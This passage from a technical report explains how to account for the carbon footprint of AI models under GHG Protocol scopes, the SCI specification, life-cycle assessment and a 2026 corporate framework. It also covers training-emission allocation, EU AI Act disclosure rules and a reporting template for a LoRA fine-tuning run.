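The Protocol sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers fuel the company burns itself, including gas in a data centre's own generators. Scope 2 covers the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 covers the rest of its value chain. A company that runs a model on its own servers reports the purchased electricity under Scope 2. If it pays for access to someone else's model, the emissions usually belong in Scope 3, Category 1 (purchased goods and services), even when it buys that access through a cloud company.

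Emissions from the same electricity therefore appear in two inventories, under Scope 2 for the data centre's owner and Scope 3 for the customer. The Protocol is designed this way because both companies can help reduce them. But adding different companies' totals counts some emissions twice.

The current electricity rules date from 2015 and remain in force during the revision. They require a location-based figure, plus a market-based one where contract information exists. The draft revision would require hourly matching, and contracted power would have to come from somewhere that could plausibly supply the place where the company uses it. For electricity without a contract, companies could no longer use the grid average in the market-based figure. They would need an emission factor that excludes power claimed by others, or a fossil-fuel factor if no such factor exists.

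None of this is settled. GHG Protocol received nearly 1,100 responses, and in July 2026 its standards board asked for more work on several alternative market-based methods. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard, Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) schedules a consultation draft for the second quarter of 2027 and the final standard for the fourth quarter of 2028. The new standard will also absorb ISO 14064-1, the equivalent standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

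GHG Protocol (2026) advises companies adopting the planned structure early to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of climate projects separately, without subtracting one from another. It also makes sense to keep each run's hourly energy readings and location in case the new rules require a recalculation.

The Protocol does not currently allow market-based accounting in Scope 3, but Bistline and colleagues recommend reporting both location-based and market-based figures for AI services, to reward providers that buy clean electricity. A company can follow both the Protocol and this recommendation by putting the location-based figure in its Scope 3 total and showing the market-based one beside it.

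### Software Carbon Intensity

ISO/IEC's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024) is an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031. The score is

SCI = (energy × carbon intensity + embodied emissions) ÷ number of functional units

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* explains that an SCI score is a rate and can never reach zero. Clean-energy contracts do not lower the score because the calculation uses only location-based carbon intensity, according to release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sci*.

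The server in the measurement example used 0.208 Wh per request, including cooling and the wait between batches. At 400 g/kWh, that electricity emits 0.083 g. The H100's embodied emissions add about 0.001 g, for a score of roughly 0.085 g per request.

Total emissions can rise even when the SCI score falls. If the operator cuts energy per request by 30% but the number of requests doubles, the score falls by about 30% while total electricity emissions rise by 40%. SCI is therefore useful for comparing two versions of a service, but a company still needs an annual total.

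The Green Software Foundation has also ratified an extension called SCI for AI. It covers six stages, from data preparation to end of life, and has separate scores for providers and consumers of a model, according to the foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?* The foundation planned to submit the extension to ISO in the second quarter of 2026, according to the timeline in its *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*.

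### Life-cycle assessment and Mistral's example

A life-cycle assessment follows a product from raw materials to disposal and usually measures several kinds of environmental harm. The French developer Mistral AI published one for its Mistral Large 2 model in July 2025. Training the model and running it for 18 months emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water and depleted minerals equivalent to 660 kg of antimony, the usual reference for measuring the use of scarce resources.

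Mistral also gave figures for a single 400-token answer from its chat assistant, excluding the user's device: 1.14 g of CO2-equivalent, 45 ml of water and 0.16 mg of antimony-equivalent. Its 18-month total combines training and use, so readers cannot work out training's share.

The emissions figure works out to 2.85 kg per million output tokens. The default factors that Bistline and colleagues propose for a large cloud provider give about 0.38 kg at the average carbon intensity of the US grid. Some of this gap may come from processing the prompt, and Mistral Large 2 is energy-intensive to run because it uses all of its 123 billion weights for every token. Even so, a default factor can be several times too low for a particular model.

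Product assessments may become easier to compare. According to Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*, GHG Protocol and ISO are writing a joint standard for product footprints but have not released a timetable.

### The August 2026 framework for corporate AI use

Bistline and colleagues include the accelerators, the rest of the server, idle capacity, cooling and power losses, hardware manufacture and training in their accounting, but exclude users' devices. They also warn that one request can involve components besides the main model, such as safety filters and a program that chooses which model answers.

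A company uses the best data it has for each AI service:

- **Spend Tier:** multiply the amount spent by 0.134 kg per dollar, the average for data processing and hosting in the United States.
- **Activity Tier:** multiply input and output tokens by typical energy factors, then by PUE and carbon intensity. Hardware and training are added per token.
- **Provider Tier:** use the provider's own emissions per token.

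Their example is an invented company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model and uses 13.2 billion input tokens and 4.4 billion output tokens. The detailed Activity Tier calculation goes as follows:

1. At 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, each group uses 4,224 kWh, or 8,448 kWh in total.
2. A PUE of 1.45 raises this to about 12,250 kWh.
3. At 282 g/kWh, the electricity emits about 3.5 tonnes.
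4. Hardware adds 0.2–0.3 tonnes and training about 1.8 tonnes, for a published total of 5.4 tonnes.

| Tier | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| Spend | 13.4 t (one figure) | |
| Activity, with one factor for all tokens | 9.1 t | Not given |
| Activity, detailed | 5.4 t | 3.7 t |
| Provider, with Google's figures as a stand-in | 4.5 t | 3.2 t |

The Spend Tier gives the highest figure here because leading models are expensive relative to the electricity they use. For a heavily subsidised service, it could give a figure that is too low instead.

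The energy factors are less certain than they appear in the calculation, because they are based on Google's 0.24 Wh per median prompt and an assumed 500 tokens per prompt, a number Google did not publish. Google's figure already includes cooling and power losses, so multiplying by PUE counts them twice. Leaving out the PUE would lower the example's total by about 1.1 tonnes.

The defaults are also poorly matched. The hardware default assumes that an H100 processes 2.4 billion tokens a year. At the example's average of 0.48 Wh per 1,000 tokens, that GPU and its share of the server would draw only 131 W on average, barely more than an idle H100 draws with a model loaded. The energy factor may suit Google's chips, but it looks too low for an H100 processing tokens at that rate.

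A fixed factor per token also works badly for coding agents, whose conversations are long and mostly cached. When providers publish no figures, model-specific estimates such as Sustainable AI Group's CLEER are an alternative, though they have the weaknesses described earlier.

To replace these assumptions, Bistline and colleagues ask providers to disclose the following, in order of priority:

| Priority | Information for each model |
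|---|---|
| Essential | Model family; average energy per 1,000 tokens; location-based and market-based emissions per million tokens; region where the model runs |
| Important | Separate energy for input and output tokens; training emissions per million tokens; share of on-site generation; PUE; period covered and expiry date |
| Optional | Hardware emissions per million tokens; method used; outside verification; water use |

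### Spreading training over a model's lifetime

Training happens once, so a per-token figure needs an estimate of how many tokens the model will process before it is retired:

training emissions per token = total training emissions ÷ lifetime tokens

Bistline and colleagues assume 10,000 tonnes and 100 trillion tokens. Changing only the lifetime has a large effect on the example company:

| Lifetime tokens | Training per million tokens | Company's share of training | Training as part of its total |
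|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1 kg | 17.6 t | 83% |
| 100 trillion | 0.1 kg | 1.76 t | About a third |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.01 kg | 0.18 t | 5% |

The paper's main finding is that training makes up 32–56% of the footprint. The range comes from dividing the same 1.8 tonnes for training by different totals, from 5.4 tonnes in the detailed location-based estimate to 3.2 tonnes in the market-based Provider Tier. The paper's summary attributes the range to different assumptions about lifetime, but every share in that range assumes the same lifetime of 100 trillion tokens. Varying the lifetime changes training's share much more, from 5% to 83%.

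A lifetime total of 100 trillion tokens may be too low for a popular model. Hausfather's coding agent processed 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks, and about 5,000 people with the same usage would reach 100 trillion in a year. But most of those tokens were cache reads. Counting cache reads the same as other tokens would assign most of the training emissions to agent users, so a report should state which tokens its lifetime total includes.

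The 10,000 tonnes is also a rough guess. Bistline and colleagues base it on figures of 11,390 tonnes and 7.0 million GPU-hours for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. At 700 W per GPU, that is 4.9 GWh, which would imply 2,300 g/kWh, nearly three times the carbon intensity of coal power. The 11,390 tonnes matches the sum of Meta's figures for the three Llama 3.1 models (420, 2,040 and 8,930 tonnes). The 10,000 tonnes may still be a fair guess for a very large model, but it is several times too high for one with 70 billion weights.

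Counting failed runs and experiments would raise the figure. Bistline and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis in which final training runs accounted for less than half of developers' research computing. Given these uncertainties, they recommend reporting training on a separate line, so that a guess about lifetime does not change the figure for serving.

### Who carries the base model's training

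A fine-tuned model depends on a base model that someone else trained. The base model's developer should report that training in full in its own inventory, and whoever fine-tunes the model should report the fine-tuning in full, including trial runs. In a product footprint, each user of the base model, or of any model made from it, can then count a share of the original training in proportion to the tokens they use.

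Reports double count emissions when each fine-tuned model's total includes everything emitted in training the base model. Meta reported 2,040 tonnes for training Llama 3.1 70B. If 1,000 companies fine-tuned it and each added that figure, their reports would total about 2 million tonnes for training that happened once. Including the base model's training would also hide the effect of the fine-tuning method, because the earlier estimate for fine-tuning this model with LoRA is only about 10 kg, nearly 200,000 times less than the original training.

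Per-token shares avoid this only if the lifetime token count includes every copy and derived model. Suppose a fine-tuned version processes 1 billion tokens. Its share of the 2,040 tonnes is 204 kg if all versions together process 10 trillion tokens, and 20 kg if they process 100 trillion. For an open model, nobody can count the tokens, since people run copies on their own machines. The safest solution is to report the developer's total on a separate line and leave it out of the fine-tuned model's total.

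Wang and colleagues note in *Hugging Carbon* that many models on Hugging Face are re-uploads, format conversions or quantized versions that involved no new training. Counting each of these as a newly trained model would inflate the total energy and carbon attributed to training.

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Bistline and colleagues would count the energy used to generate those outputs toward the student's total, but not the energy used to train the teacher. They compare this to recycled aluminium, which is assigned the emissions from reprocessing but not from the original smelting. The comparison fits fine-tuning less well, because a fine-tuned model keeps using the base model's weights.

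### What the law requires and what developers disclose

Article 53 and Annex XI of the EU AI Act require providers of general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models, to document each model's energy consumption. Providers that have not measured the energy can estimate it from the computing resources they used. Providers must give the documentation to the authorities on request, but they do not have to publish it or convert the energy into emissions. Open models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

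Most people who fine-tune a model do not take on these duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, they normally become providers only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used for the original training. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model from the earlier estimate with LoRA on 100 million tokens would use less than 1/200,000 of the computation used to train it.

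Climate disclosure rules that are not specific to AI affect many more companies. GHG Protocol reports that more than 40 jurisdictions are adopting or planning to adopt IFRS S2, an international disclosure standard that requires emissions figures in line with the Protocol. The EU's sustainability reporting rules also draw on the Protocol, and California's Senate Bill 253 will require companies to disclose all three scopes. Under these rules, a company's use of AI may appear only as a small part of its Scope 3 total.

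Voluntary disclosures are incomplete. Meta publishes GPU-hours and training emissions for its Llama models, but the emissions figures leave out cooling and server components other than the GPUs. Google publishes a per-prompt figure that excludes training. Amazon's cloud business has reported emissions by service and region since April 2026, but not per token. Microsoft's cloud reports do not separate AI services from other services.

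Customers may also lack data of their own. Companies that call a model through an API can usually count their tokens, but chat assistants and coding tools often show only credits or numbers of interactions, which may leave the Spend Tier as the only option.

### A reporting template for a fine-tuned model

Memory and energy need separate entries because memory use can fall while energy use rises, as it did with QLoRA in Akhmetzhanov and Park's tests. The entries below describe an invented LoRA run on Llama 3.1 8B, except for Meta's figure for training the original model.

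| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| **Model and result** | |
| Base model, method and number format | Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA at rank 16, 16-bit weights |
| Training data | 100 million tokens, one pass |
| Quality on held-out test | 84% correct; base model 71% |
| **Memory** | |
| Peak GPU memory in use | 38 GB |
| GPUs reserved, with capacity | One H100, 80 GB |
| Weights when served | 16 GB, adapter merged |
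| **Energy** | |
| Running time of final run | 2.25 hours |
| GPU energy, idle draw included | 1.35 kWh |
| Server energy | 1.63 kWh |
| Facility energy | 1.96 kWh at a PUE of 1.2 |
| Trial and failed runs, facility energy | 1.20 kWh for five trials |
| Instruments | GPU energy counter; server power meter |
| Serving energy | 0.25 J per output token, GPU only, batch size 64 |
| **Emissions of final run and trials** | |
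| Location-based | 1.26 kg at 400 g/kWh |
| Market-based | 0.47 kg at 150 g/kWh |
| Embodied, GPU board only | 0.02 kg for 3.6 GPU-hours |
| **Base model, not in the totals above** | |
| Original training | 420 t, location-based, published by Meta |
| Share allocated to this model | None; lifetime tokens unknown |
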